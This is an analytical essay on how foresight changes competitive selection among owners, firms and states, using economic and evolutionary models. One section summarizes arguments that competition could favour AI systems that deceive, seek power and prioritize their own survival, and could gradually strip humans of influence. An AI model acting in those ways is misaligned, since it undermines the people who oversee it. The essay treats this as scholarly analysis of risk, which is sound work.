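# How people, firms and states change strategy when they see competitive selection coming

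## Why foresight matters when competitors are selected

Selection is change in a population that happens because some of its members grow or survive better than others, whether or not anyone intends it. Charles Darwin described it in plants and animals, but it applies wherever the members of a population differ, stay much the same from one period to the next, and do better or worse because of how they differ. Firms in a market, states in a region and private fortunes all fit that description. The members don't have to reproduce. *The Selfish Machine?*, a philosophical study of evolution and artificial intelligence (AI) by Boudry and Friederich, lists empires and human societies among the populations whose fitter members simply grow larger, though it treats this as a marginal case of Darwinian evolution.

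Theories of competition often use selection to predict where a population will end up. If a behavior makes those who adopt it grow faster than everyone else, it should come to dominate, even if few people wanted it. This prediction is simplest for genes, which have no foresight. People, companies and governments can anticipate selection by watching who is gaining on them and guessing who will gain next. They may then change course years before they would start to lose, refuse to change, or agree with their rivals that none of them will change.

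Here, a principal is a person, firm or state for whom agents such as employees, soldiers or AI systems act. A growth-maximizing strategy is whatever conduct makes a principal's share of resources grow fastest, even if it sacrifices things such as leisure, safety or the freedom of a state's citizens. The growth-maximizing strategy depends on the circumstances and on what rivals do. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025) that competitiveness need not form a single ranking, since A may beat B, and B beat C, while C beats A.

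Before selection can favor new conduct, something has to produce it. Blind variation produces conduct without regard to whether it will succeed, as genetic mutation does with traits. In directed variation, someone chooses new conduct because they expect it to serve an aim. Boudry and Friederich give the example of aircraft design, which mixes the two. Engineers tried many things that failed, but they understood enough aerodynamics to guess which changes were worth trying. When a directed change passes to successors, writers often call the process Lamarckian, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives.

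### Ten owners with obedient AIs

A population can change in two quite different ways. Suppose ten owners each hold 100 units of capital, and each has AI systems that do all the work and follow instructions exactly. Capital returns 10 percent a year. Two owners reinvest 90 percent of their return and spend the rest, so their capital grows 9 percent a year. The other eight reinvest half, so theirs grows 5 percent.

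The two high reinvestors start with a fifth of all capital. If nobody changes strategy, they hold half of it after about 37 years and nine-tenths after about 96. They come to control most of the economy even though no owner has become poorer, no AI has disobeyed, and there are still only two high reinvestors.

The mix can also shift because owners change strategy. If three of the eight low reinvestors see the trend on the first day and raise their reinvestment rate to nine-tenths, high reinvestors immediately hold half the capital, before any owner's capital has grown faster than another's.

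The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price devised for biology but which contains no reference to genes, separates these routes. Let z be the fraction of the return that an owner reinvests and w the factor by which that owner's capital grows in a year, and weight every average by capital. The change in the average reinvestment rate is then:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w · Δz) / w̄

The covariance term measures selection. It is positive when owners who reinvest more also grow more. The remaining term measures changes in owners' own conduct and is zero if nobody switches. In the example, the average reinvestment rate starts at 58 percent, and a year of unequal growth raises it by about a quarter of a percentage point. If a single low reinvestor switches at the end of that year, the average rises by about four more points, roughly sixteen times the effect of unequal growth. Unequal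 growth takes decades to transform this population, but owners can switch as soon as they form a belief, even a mistaken one, about where it is heading.

Economies have not worked like the example so far, because accumulation has tended to correct itself. *Capital in the 22nd Century* explains that a third hammer adds little while people have only two hands, so accumulating capital lowers its return and raises wages. Once machines can do all the work, this correction stops. Nearly all income then comes from investments, and people who persistently save more than others keep pulling ahead, unless a heavy tax on capital, a war or a spendthrift heir reduces their wealth. In the end, almost everything belongs to those who were wealthiest at the transition, and among them to the ones who saved most and invested for the highest long-run return. This divergence follows if low savers keep saving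 little as they watch their share shrink, and whether they would depends on their foresight.

### Losing influence to competition without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition could strip humans of influence even if no AI system escapes control and seizes power, the usual scenario in warnings about advanced AI. In the paper's account, economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. Pay for labor has made up around 60 percent of United States output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator's police can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues consider this dependence at least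 as important as deliberate steering, and easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

AI could gradually remove firms' and states' dependence on people. Firms that keep strict human oversight of their investments and supply chains lose ground to firms that let faster AI systems decide, and states that rely on humans for defense and economic planning lose ground to states that don't. As AI profits replace wages as the source of tax revenue, governments have less reason to keep their citizens educated, content or represented. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil income and can ignore their populations. In the worst case, people can no longer obtain the resources they need to live, even though each AI system may have carried out its instructions faithfully.

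Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy also influences the state, and the state influences its voters, so a healthy state may not rescue a failing economy and voters may not rescue the state. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on shaping law and public opinion, which lets them replace more workers. A government that steps in to support the unemployed gains leverage over them, and they no longer have the influence over it that they once did.

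*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that states that do not prioritize accumulating power are likely to lose influence to those that do, and that this may lead to catastrophe even if the AI is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its makers intended. Alignment may not prevent this because the selection acts on the states that the AI serves.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that this account takes uninterrupted progress in AI for granted. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AIs do obey, whoever owns the capital keeps the income from it, so extreme power for a few humans is likelier than a loss of power by all. That is a serious objection to the claim about humanity as a whole, but a weaker one to the claim that competition selects among owners, since the ten-owner example predicts roughly this outcome, a world controlled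 by a handful of the most relentless accumulators.

### What the argument assumes about owners who can see it coming

Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the trend and coordinate to stop it, and answer "not necessarily." They assume that owners and officials may understand the trend well but still respond to their immediate incentives. Anyone who holds out alone eventually loses out to someone who does not. Rules that limit AI also limit the wealth it can create, and the more wealth is lost this way, the more people gain by evading the rules. A country that forgoes this wealth to protect its citizens' influence may find that the strongest economies belong to states whose citizens have the least influence.

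Foresight even speeds up the process in one of their mechanisms, which they call anticipatory disinvestment. Firms and individuals who expect machines to take over a kind of work stop paying to train people for it and spend the money on AI instead. Human skill in that work then declines before any machine can do the job, which makes the expected replacement more likely and more necessary.

So the argument needs the premise that it is hard for principals to act together, compared with what each can gain by going ahead alone. Kulveit and colleagues call for international coordination and think there is still time to intervene, but they do not estimate how strong the competitive pressure is or how it compares with the wish of powerful people to stay in charge. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, conceded in reply to a critic that the main question is how hard it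 is to coordinate, and wrote that if it is very hard, "we might walk into a trap with eyes wide open." In an interview with Rob Wiblin (2025), he compared future humans to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, but still mostly missed the new wealth. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* rejects the premise that acting together is so hard, on the ground that a few leaders with truthful AI advisers would manage to coordinate.

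### Selection among AIs and selection among their owners

An earlier argument applied selection to the AI systems themselves. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) uses biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three because many designs will compete and companies with weaker designs will copy stronger ones. An AI told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, and will generally outperform it. Competition would therefore spread systems that deceive, seek power and prioritize their own survival, and could do so quickly because AI generations may last minutes. Hendrycks allows that coordination on an unprecedented scale could stop this.

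Boudry and Friederich answer that Lewontin's conditions also hold for dogs, which breeders have made meek and obedient. The result of selection depends on who does the selecting. As long as people decide which AI systems to build, copy and discard, those systems resemble domestic animals more than wild ones, and Hendrycks's conclusion follows only if AIs begin to reproduce beyond human control. This argument is persuasive about AIs, but it makes the outcome depend on what the breeders want, and Boudry and Friederich note that some breeders want fighting dogs and that armies will want lethal machines. If competition eliminates the owners who choose gentle systems, obedient AI offers no protection against selection, because selection is then acting on the owners.

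Recent work on AI populations reaches the same conclusion. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) finds that selection can favor aligned systems if those systems depend on people to restore them after failures and people restore the aligned ones first. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), alignment lasts only if people reliably penalize systems that deviate. This vigilance takes effort, and *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* warns that people who contribute nothing may share the benefit. Whether humans keep selecting for good behavior in AIs therefore depends partly on whether they can avoid undercutting one another.

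### Faster convergence, collective exit, or the same conduct for different ends

If competitors understand that selection is predicted to favor growth-maximizing conduct, does that understanding lead them to adopt it sooner, or does it let them opt out?

In the ten-owner economy, foresight could speed up the shift to high reinvestment. An owner who works out that high reinvestors will hold half of all capital within four decades may decide to become one now. Each switch shrinks the share that the remaining low reinvestors can expect to keep, which gives them a further reason to switch. The population could complete in a few years a change that would have taken a century through unequal growth alone, and owners who enjoyed spending half their income would give that up long before any rival forced them to.

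The same forecast could lead the ten to agree that nobody will reinvest more than half. Their shares would then stay where they are. Anyone who broke the agreement would grow four percentage points a year faster than the others, and would need about 59 years to go from a tenth of all capital to half. The others would have plenty of time to notice and respond. Each might also suspect that someone else will break the agreement first.

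An intermediate possibility is that an owner adopts the winning conduct but keeps their own aims, reinvesting nine-tenths for a generation so that they can later spend the larger fortune on whatever they cared about from the start. Carlsmith discusses this as the strategy-stealing assumption, a term he takes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The assumption is roughly that good values carry no inherent disadvantage in competition, because those who hold them can copy whatever works. Conduct would then converge while aims stayed as varied as before, provided that the winning conduct leaves owners something to spend and a time to spend it.

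## Intended and blind variation in theories of firms and cultures

In each of these outcomes, owners choose how to act with some idea of where it will lead. Economists have argued since 1950 over whether a theory of competition needs to assume this, and scholars of cultural change have had much the same argument.

### Markets that select among guesses

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian began by challenging the textbook idea that firms maximize profit. He argued that "maximize profit" is useless as an instruction to a firm that cannot foresee the results of its actions. Each action has a range of possible outcomes, and these ranges overlap. An action with a higher average return may also carry a greater risk of a large loss, and nobody can tell until afterwards which action would have earned more.

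In a market, firms that make a profit survive and firms that keep losing money disappear, whatever the reasoning behind their decisions. A firm only has to do better than its actual rivals, even if they are all performing poorly.

To show how little foresight this requires, Alchian imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has gas stations. An economist who knows which road has them can predict where people will still be driving later, even though none of the drivers knows. If the gas stations move to another road, the traffic moves there too, although no driver has changed course.

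The lucky drivers would seem to have chosen wisely. Alchian illustrated this with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when its players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm's survival for a century is therefore weak evidence of good judgment unless we know how many firms started out.

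Alchian applied the same reasoning to wages. Suppose wages rise and every employer tells a researcher that it has not adjusted its workforce. Firms that already used less labor for each unit of capital now have lower costs than the rest, so they are more likely to survive. The average surviving firm uses less labor even though no firm has changed. In the Price equation, the whole change comes from the covariance term.

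Alchian wrote that motivation and foresight, "while sufficient, are not necessary," but he did not believe that firms act at random, and he then restored some of both to his account. In his account, firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, which is how customary markups and advertising policies arise. Some copy badly and stumble on something better, which others then copy.

Firms also experiment, but Alchian doubted that experiments would lead any one firm to the best strategy. The firm would have to be able to tell whether a trial succeeded, which is hard when its surroundings are changing too. It would also have to be able to reach the best strategy without getting worse along the way. A nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks can climb to the top of one rock but may never reach the top of the mound, because it would first have to climb down.

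How common a strategy becomes therefore depends on how likely firms are to try it and how likely it is to survive. Foresight changes which strategies firms try, and a market can select only from those. But Alchian also pointed out that careful people reach different conclusions when the evidence is poor. As a group, their decisions may look random.

*One analogy can hide another* (2009), a study of Alchian's early career, notes that evolutionary economists and mainstream economists both claim his article as part of their own tradition. The mainstream reading resembles Milton Friedman's 1953 argument that economists may treat firms as if they maximize profits, because the market removes the firms that don't. Alchian had claimed only that the surviving firms are better than their rivals, and all of them may be far from the best strategy available.

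### Penrose on motives and the power to change the market

The economist Edith Penrose replied in 1952 that the comparison with biology leaves out the conscious motives that best explain firms. According to Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, she considered these motives, above all the search for profit, essential to any theory of the firm, and thought economists should drop any biological analogy that had no room for them.

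Penrose also thought that Alchian's assumption that firms act at random undermined his conclusion. Tokumaru explains in *Innovation and Organization* that she believed competition weeds out badly adapted firms only if firms have a motive to compete. An owner who does not care about profit need not expand a profitable business.

Her most damaging objection is that firms can change the conditions that decide who survives. Firms that face uncertainty often try to reduce it by changing the market. Their rivals react, which changes the market again. An economist who knows what it takes to survive today therefore cannot say who will survive in the end.

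Nooteboom (2007), in *Organization, Evolution, Cognition and Dynamic Capabilities*, gives an example of a firm changing the conditions in this way. A large company had developed a cotton carpet whose pile flattens underfoot but recovers when vacuumed. The standard quality test penalized flattening and so favored wool. The carpet could not compete effectively until the company persuaded the certifiers to allow vacuuming before inspection. This is like a driver in Alchian's story getting the gas stations moved to the road they are already on. Nooteboom adds that the attempt might have failed, and that even the most powerful company cannot shape its whole market.

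Penrose also worried that comparing the growth of firms to a natural process makes it seem inevitable and draws attention away from ethics and public policy. She quoted the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller, who had likened growing a large business to growing a splendid rose, which requires the gardener to sacrifice the buds around it. Levallois reports that she later became more sympathetic to evolutionary economics and told the economist Geoffrey Hodgson that she had revised her opinion.

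Alchian could have accepted much of this, since he never denied that firms have motives. But the point about market conditions weakens his claim that economists can predict the survivors without knowing what firms intend. It also applies to forecasts that growth-maximizing conduct will win, because these assume that competitors won't change the rules of competition.

### Choices that are directed and still partly blind

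The psychologist Donald Campbell described the growth of knowledge as blind variation and selective retention. People and animals produce variants, most fail, and those that work persist. His 1974 definition of blindness, as Nooteboom summarizes it, requires that variants be independent of one another and of the environment, that they be uncorrelated with the solution, and that later ones not correct earlier ones. Much human invention is not blind by this standard, as when an engineer corrects an earlier attempt by strengthening the part that broke in the last test.

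Campbell later argued that foresight reaches only as far as past experience. Geoffrey Hodgson and the management theorist Thorbjørn Knudsen take up this argument in *Why We Need a Generalized Darwinism* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2006). They argue that effective foresight has to rest on tested knowledge, so nobody can work out the odds of success for something truly new. Nooteboom rejects that last step. He argues that past failures can suggest where to look for improvements, which raises the chance of success above that of a blind guess even if nobody can put a number on it. He seems to be right, because even inaccurate foresight can change a population if it makes useful changes more common than they would be by chance.

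The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter combined deliberate change with selection in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). Winter had earlier tested Friedman's argument with models of an industry. He recalls in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016) that the survival of profit maximizers depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned.

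Selection requires, among other things, that firms behave consistently, because it takes time and cannot favor conduct that firms change at random every year. Winter therefore distinguished a firm's actions from the rules that produce them, such as rules for setting prices or deciding how much to invest. Tokumaru describes how, when profitable firms grow and unprofitable ones shrink, the market can settle where every remaining firm breaks even. Some of these firms may follow rules that do not maximize profit, but competition does not remove them because they lose no money at those prices.

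The 1982 book calls such rules routines, the regular ways in which a firm produces, prices and invests. Firms keep their routines while profits are satisfactory. When profits fall too low, they search for alternatives, either close to their current routines or among those of other firms, and adopt any that look more profitable. Meanwhile, profitable firms expand.

Nelson and Winter's firms change deliberately, but in response to poor results they have already had. An owner who raises their reinvestment rate decades before rivals could outgrow them is instead responding to a forecast. Waiting for losses can also harm a firm, because routines are often hard to change.

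### Three meanings of "Lamarckian"

Nelson and Winter called this theory Lamarckian because firms in it can change their routines in response to experience. Many other social scientists have used the word for social evolution in general. In *Dismantling Lamarckism*, Hodgson and Knudsen (2006) argue that the label is misleading. They first distinguish three meanings of the term.

Some writers use "Lamarckian" for evolution in which will, choice and anticipation play a part. Hodgson and Knudsen accept that society evolves this way, and they find this compatible with Darwin, who thought that even simple animals show a little reason. They object only to treating purpose as having no evolutionary origin. Lamarck himself emphasized neither will nor choice, and the association comes from his hostile critic Georges Cuvier. Hodgson and Knudsen set aside another sense of the word, a tendency toward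 greater complexity, because few people now use it. They concentrate on the main sense, the inheritance of acquired characteristics.

An organism's genotype is the set of inherited instructions for building it, and its phenotype is the organism that results, including its behavior. In Lamarckian inheritance, a giraffe that stretched its neck would have to alter its own genetic instructions for neck length and pass the altered instructions to its young. Without this requirement, every kind of spreading would count as Lamarckian. Hodgson disputes the view in the title of his 2011 note, *Social Evolution is Lamarckian*. He gives the example of a dog that catches fleas and passes some to another dog, which no biologist would call inheritance.

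Hodgson and Knudsen then look for the same two steps in society, treating habits as the instructions and behavior as the result. Suppose a shopkeeper starts greeting customers by name, and repetition turns this into a habit. Her behavior has changed her own instructions, which is the first step. A rival who copies her behavior may form the habit too, but he could have copied it even if she had done it only once. The change in her habit therefore played no part in passing the behavior on to him.

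If ideas are the instructions, someone who passes on an idea passes on an instruction, not an acquired characteristic. Hodgson concludes that the Lamarckian label is "misleading rather than strictly wrong," and complains that other writers have taken him to deny the possibility of Lamarckian inheritance altogether.

The argument looks weaker for firms that write their routines down. A restaurant chain that rewrites its manual after a bad year and gives the new version to every branch it opens seems to meet both conditions, because experience has changed the instructions and the new branches inherit the change. Hodgson and Knudsen accept that firms can alter their own routines, so their disagreement with Nelson and Winter may be largely about the word "Lamarckian".

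Hodgson and Knudsen's more important point is that acquired improvements cannot replace selection. Animals acquire injuries and infirmities as well as useful traits, so a giraffe that inherited everything its mother acquired would inherit her rheumatism too. Something has to keep harmful acquisitions from accumulating, and they argue that only natural selection can explain how this happens. Societies face a similar problem, since crazes and panics would swamp tested knowledge if they all lasted.

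### Why intention does not refute a Darwinian account

In *Why We Need a Generalized Darwinism*, Hodgson and Knudsen call a process Darwinian if it involves variation, inheritance and selection. The variation need not be random, so it can come from deliberate invention as well as from mutation. Intentions also have causes in people's instincts, habits and experience, and a full explanation has to include those causes. Once people have acted on their intentions, the results still have to survive competition with what others have done.

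The economist John R. Commons contrasted the "artificial" selection of institutions by people with natural selection in biology. Hodgson and Knudsen answer that societies that select on purpose may also compete with one another, which can lead to further selection that nobody controls.

This is a good reply to Penrose's claim that motives rule out the analogy. But it shows only that selection can operate among people who plan, not how strong selection is compared with their plans. Hodgson and Knudsen themselves hold that Darwinian principles are never enough to explain an outcome.

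*Foresight in cultural evolution* (Mesoudi, 2007) answers critics who say that culture cannot evolve in Darwin's sense because people guide it. Mesoudi thinks they confuse foresight with clairvoyance. If people knew for certain what would succeed, selection would play no role. But people extrapolate from the past, and other organisms do something similar in a limited way. Rats readily learn to connect an upset stomach with tastes and smells but not with sights and sounds, which serves them well because food is the most likely cause. Starving bacteria mutate faster, which makes a useful mutation more likely, although the bacteria cannot direct their mutations.

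Mesoudi also argues that human foresight is less accurate than people assume. Thomas Edison intended his phonograph of 1877 mainly for office dictation and opposed its use for music, which became its main purpose. The inventors of radio and the computer also misjudged how their inventions would be used, and accident played a part in the discovery of penicillin, X-rays and Teflon. Edison's notebooks show that he deliberately used rules of thumb, such as pursuing several lines of investigation at once, which made success more likely even though he could only partly foresee what form it would take.

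These examples concern inventions, where foresight is probably weakest. Recognizing that a rival's existing strategy is winning requires much less foresight, and in the ten-owner economy it requires only a compound-interest calculation. People may therefore see quite well which existing conduct is gaining ground even if they can barely predict which new conduct will succeed.

### Guided variation against selection

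The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson gave directed change a mathematical form in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). In what they call guided variation, people take over conduct from others, adjust it in a direction they prefer, and pass on the adjusted version. Let z be the average conduct in a population, and let H be the learners' target, the conduct they would reach if they kept adjusting. In each round they move a fraction a of the way there:

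z′ = z + a(H − z)

If nothing else affects the population, its conduct ends up at H. No competitor has to fail or shrink for this to happen.

Now add selection toward the growth-maximizing conduct G. As a simple sketch, suppose that selection closes a fraction s of the remaining distance in each round:

z′ = z + a(H − z) + s(G − z)

The population stops moving when the two changes cancel out. This happens at:

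z* = (aH + sG) / (a + s)

The resting point is an average of H and G, weighted by the strength of learning and the strength of selection.

Suppose the competitors' target is 0 and the growth-maximizing conduct is 1. In each round, learning moves conduct a fifth of the way to 0 (a = 0.2) and selection moves it a twentieth of the way to 1 (s = 0.05). The resting point is 0.05/0.25, or 0.2. A population that starts at 1 falls to 0.8 after one round, 0.65 after two and about 0.25 after ten.

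Directed variation can therefore offset selection, but only while competitors keep correcting. At the resting point, selection raises the average by 0.04 each round and learning lowers it by the same amount. If learning weakened to a = 0.05, the resting point would rise to 0.5. If people stopped adjusting, even very weak selection would eventually raise the average to 1.

The same capacity to learn speeds up convergence when people aim at the growth-maximizing conduct. With H = 1, the population closes a quarter of the gap each round instead of a twentieth, so it covers half the distance in two to three rounds, while selection alone would need about fourteen. Foresight can also change the target, if competitors who would have preferred 0 conclude that they had better aim for 1.

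The sketch treats s as fixed, but the strength of selection depends on how much competitors differ. If they all behave alike, selection stops, because no competitor's conduct makes it grow faster than the others. Learning toward a shared target tends to make competitors alike. If each one moves a fifth of the way to H in every round, the difference between any two also shrinks by a fifth per round, and only about a tenth of it is left after ten rounds. Selection then fades, and the population moves past 0.2 toward 0.

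Mistakes slow this process down. People who aim at the same target but misjudge the results of their actions, as Edison did, will miss it by different amounts, and selection can act on those differences.

Selection also returns when an outsider enters with different conduct. A newcomer who shares the others' target will soon resemble them, but one who aims at 1 will stay at 1. Suppose such a newcomer starts with 1 percent of all resources and grows 9 percent a year, while the established competitors grow 5 percent. The newcomer will hold half of all resources after about 123 years, even if the established competitors keep their conduct at 0 throughout.

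## How fast a winning strategy spreads by selection and by choice

That newcomer's strategy would win far sooner if the established competitors adopted it instead of waiting to be outgrown. Two standard equations show how much sooner.

The replicator equation describes selection. The mathematicians Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker published it in 1978:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that uses strategy i, dxᵢ/dt is the speed at which that share changes, πᵢ is the strategy's payoff, and π̄ is the share-weighted average payoff across the population. Payoffs are growth rates, so a strategy that grows three percentage points a year faster than average increases its share by 3 percent a year, even if nobody has noticed. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, call this the natural model for biology, where payoffs are closely tied to reproduction, but say that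 social and economic applications may need other rules.

One such rule is best response, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and Akihiko Matsui turned into an equation in 1991:

dx/dt = r(BR(x) − x)

In this equation, x lists each strategy's share of the population, and r is the rate at which people reconsider their strategy. BR(x), the best response to x, is a population in which everyone uses the strategy with the highest payoff against the current mix. If two strategies tie for best, BR(x) can be any mixture of them. Viossat (2012), in *Game dynamics and Nash equilibria*, describes people in this model as switching "rationally, but myopically." They know exactly which strategy has the highest payoff now, but they don't consider how the mix will change after they switch.

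### Ninety-two years or nine

Suppose that growth-maximizing conduct always makes an owner's resources grow faster than the alternative, by d a year. If a share x of all resources belongs to owners who use it, its growth exceeds the average by d(1 − x), so the replicator equation becomes:

dx/dt = d·x(1 − x)

The product x(1 − x) measures how varied the population is. It is close to zero when almost everyone behaves alike and largest when the population is evenly split, so selection is slow at the beginning and the end. The winning strategy takes 2·ln(99)/d to spread from 1 percent to 99 percent of the population, or about 92 years if its growth advantage d is 0.1 a year.

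Now let owners choose, and suppose they want whatever grows fastest. Growth-maximizing conduct is then always the best response, so everyone who reconsiders adopts it and nobody leaves it. Evilsizor and Lanchier (2013), in *Evolutionary games on the lattice*, derive this case from a model in which each player reconsiders at random moments. If all owners have equal resources, the share grows at a rate of:

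dx/dt = r(1 − x)

The strategy now takes ln(99)/r years to spread from 1 percent to 99 percent. If owners reconsider every two years on average, r is 0.5 and the change takes about 9 years.

| Share reached, starting from 1 percent | By selection | By choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 24 years | 10 weeks |
| 50 percent | 46 years | 1.4 years |
| 90 percent | 68 years | 4.6 years |
| 99 percent | 92 years | 9.2 years |

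Most of the difference in speed comes early. The strategy takes 24 years to reach a tenth of the population by selection, because the few owners who use it have to grow, but only weeks by choice, because the other 99 percent can all switch.

The second equation does not include the size of the advantage. If the advantage of growth-maximizing conduct were only a tenth as large, selection would take more than nine centuries. Choice would still take nine years, as long as owners could detect the smaller difference and thought it worth acting on. Choice would take 92 years if owners reconsidered only once every twenty years on average.

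These figures assume that owners see what pays best, can afford to switch and want growth. The assumption that they want growth matters most, because a payoff in the replicator equation has to be growth, whereas in the best-response equation it can be anything the owner values. If owners would rather spend their income than use it to grow, their choices work against selection, as in guided variation.

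### Strategies that nobody uses yet

If nobody uses a strategy, x is zero and the replicator equation gives no change, however high the strategy's payoff would be. The best-response equation gives a change of r, the highest it can give. In *Deterministic Equations for Stochastic Spatial Evolutionary Games*, Hwang, Katsoulakis and Rey-Bellet (2010) call rules that can introduce an unused strategy "innovative" and rules that can't "non-innovative".

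Imitation is grouped with selection here because people can copy only strategies that someone else is using. In the model in Cimini's *Evolutionary network games* (2017), a strategy that has died out never returns, even though players sometimes mistakenly copy a neighbor who earned less than they did. A lost strategy can return under best response, and Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) give this as one reason for studying best response in *Promotion of cooperation on networks?*.

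So growth-maximizing conduct can return to a population even after its last practitioner has gone, if an owner remembers it and expects to gain from it. But in best-response models, people can only choose from strategies the modeler has listed. These models don't explain how anyone thinks of a new strategy, which is the part of foresight that Edison and other inventors found hardest.

### Selection without deaths

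The replicator equation can also describe a population in which nobody fails, shrinks or dies. The economist Karl Schlag reached this result in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (1996), where he studied how a person with little information should copy others. In his model, people repeatedly choose among actions with uncertain payoffs that lie within a known range. After each round, everyone sees what one other person did and earned, but remembers nothing from earlier rounds. Schlag looked for rules that never lower a person's expected payoff from one round to the next, whatever the actions pay.

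Copying anyone who did better fails this test. Suppose a safe crop earns 4 every season, while a risky crop earns 10 with a probability of 45 percent and otherwise nothing, for an average of 4.5. When a farmer growing the safe crop and a farmer growing the risky one compare results, the risky crop has done worse 55 percent of the time. More farmers therefore switch to the safe crop than away from it, and in a large population the risky crop eventually disappears despite its higher average.

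Schlag proved that a rule passes the test only if people change actions solely by copying others, and the net rate at which they switch from one action to another is proportional to the difference in what the two actions earned. The best such rule is never to copy someone who did worse, and to copy someone who did better with a probability equal to the gap in earnings divided by the range of possible earnings.

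In the farming example, earnings range from 0 to 10. A safe farmer who sees a harvest worth 10 switches with probability 6/10, and a risky farmer who has earned nothing and sees a harvest worth 4 switches with probability 4/10. Multiplying each probability by how often that case arises gives 27 percent for switches to the risky crop and 22 percent for switches away from it. The effects of lucky and unlucky harvests cancel out, so the difference of 5 percentage points equals the gap in average earnings, 0.5, divided by the range of 10.

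If everyone in a large population follows this rule and meets others at random, the share of each action changes as follows:

change in xᵢ per round = xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄) / range

This is the replicator equation in discrete steps. The risky crop would take about 184 seasons to spread from 1 percent of farmers to 99 percent, and no farmer would go bankrupt. The approximation holds for a limited number of rounds in a large enough population. Most people end up using the best action that anyone was using at the start.

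A slow, S-shaped rise in a strategy's use is poor evidence that its opponents were eliminated, because cautious copying produces the same curve. The Price equation would separate the two cases. In the farmers' case, all of the change would come from people changing their own behavior, and none from unequal growth.

*Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024) shows that imitation matches the replicator equation only if copying is proportional, meaning that the chance of switching is a linear function of the payoff gap. The chance is not linear under the Fermi rule, a widely used alternative that adds random noise to people's decisions. Populations that use this rule do not follow the replicator equation even when they are infinitely large.

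### Neighbors who copy and neighbors who calculate

Copying and best response can also lead to different outcomes, because people who copy look at who is doing well, while people who calculate look at what would benefit them most in their own position. Cimini gives an example in which each player can give something up to provide a good that also benefits their neighbors, and one provider nearby is enough. A free rider next to a provider gets the benefit without giving anything up, so free riders always look more successful than the providers next to them. Providers therefore copy free riders until nobody provides anything, even though any single player would then gain by providing again. Players who choose a best response provide when none of their neighbors do, so the population settles into a mix of providers and free riders.

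In the Prisoner's Dilemma, copying can have the opposite effect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Roca and colleagues describe a 1992 study by Martin Nowak and Robert May, who placed players on a grid and had each copy the neighbor with the highest payoff. Cooperators survived in clusters. Those inside a cluster earned more than the defectors along its edge, so players near the edge had successful cooperators to copy.

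Best response removes this protection. A player who chooses whatever pays best against their neighbors' present choices always defects, however well the cooperators inside the cluster are doing. Roca and colleagues simulated best response on grids, random networks and networks with a few highly connected members. When half the players began as cooperators, the kind of network barely affected the outcome. The researchers add that copying protects cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma only if people copy their best-paid neighbor. Copying in proportion to the payoff gap had little effect.

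Calculation sometimes supports cooperation better than imitation does. In the game described in *Restoring spatial cooperation with myopic agents in a three-strategy social dilemma* (2023), placing imitators on a grid harms cooperation, and best response restores it. *Myopic Best Response as a Double-Edged Mechanism in Networked Social Dilemmas* (Takesue, 2026) finds that best response can both help and harm cooperation within one game. Two people can share a task at a cost of 1 each, one can do it for both at a cost of 2, or either can use a private solution that costs between 1 and 2. When each person has two neighbors, cooperation survives if the private solution costs more than 1.5 and the task is worth more than 3. With eight neighbors, the task need only be worth about 2.1, but the private solution must cost nearly 1.9. Earlier simulations of the same game with imitation found that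 networks helped cooperators.

Location also affects speed. Hwang and colleagues studied games in which people do best by matching those around them. When people imitated close neighbors, regions with different strategies could persist side by side, and the change to the better strategy was extremely slow. When people instead chose their best response with slight noise, the population converged exponentially fast everywhere. In Evilsizor and Lanchier's model of best response on an infinite grid, the strategy that gains more from being matched always takes over, however rare it is at the start. In a population without neighborhoods, that strategy can lose if it starts below a certain share.

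### Ending up with different winners

Even without neighborhoods, selection and choice can favor different strategies. Consider an industry with an old standard and two new ones, B and C, which do not work together. A firm's payoff depends on its own standard and on that of the firm it deals with:

| | Dealing with an old-standard firm | Dealing with a B firm | Dealing with a C firm |
|---|---|---|---|
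| Old standard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 1 |

At first, 90 percent of firms use the old standard, 9 percent use B and 1 percent use C. C has the highest payoff, at 2.71 compared with 1.98 for B. Every firm that reconsiders therefore chooses C, which remains the best response until every firm uses it.

Under selection, C also grows fastest at first, but from a very small base. B overtakes the old standard while C is still rare. C's advantage came from dealing with old-standard firms, and it disappears as those firms do. C never reaches a tenth of the population, and B wins. Every firm then earns 2 per deal, whereas the firms that chose rationally at each step end up earning 1.

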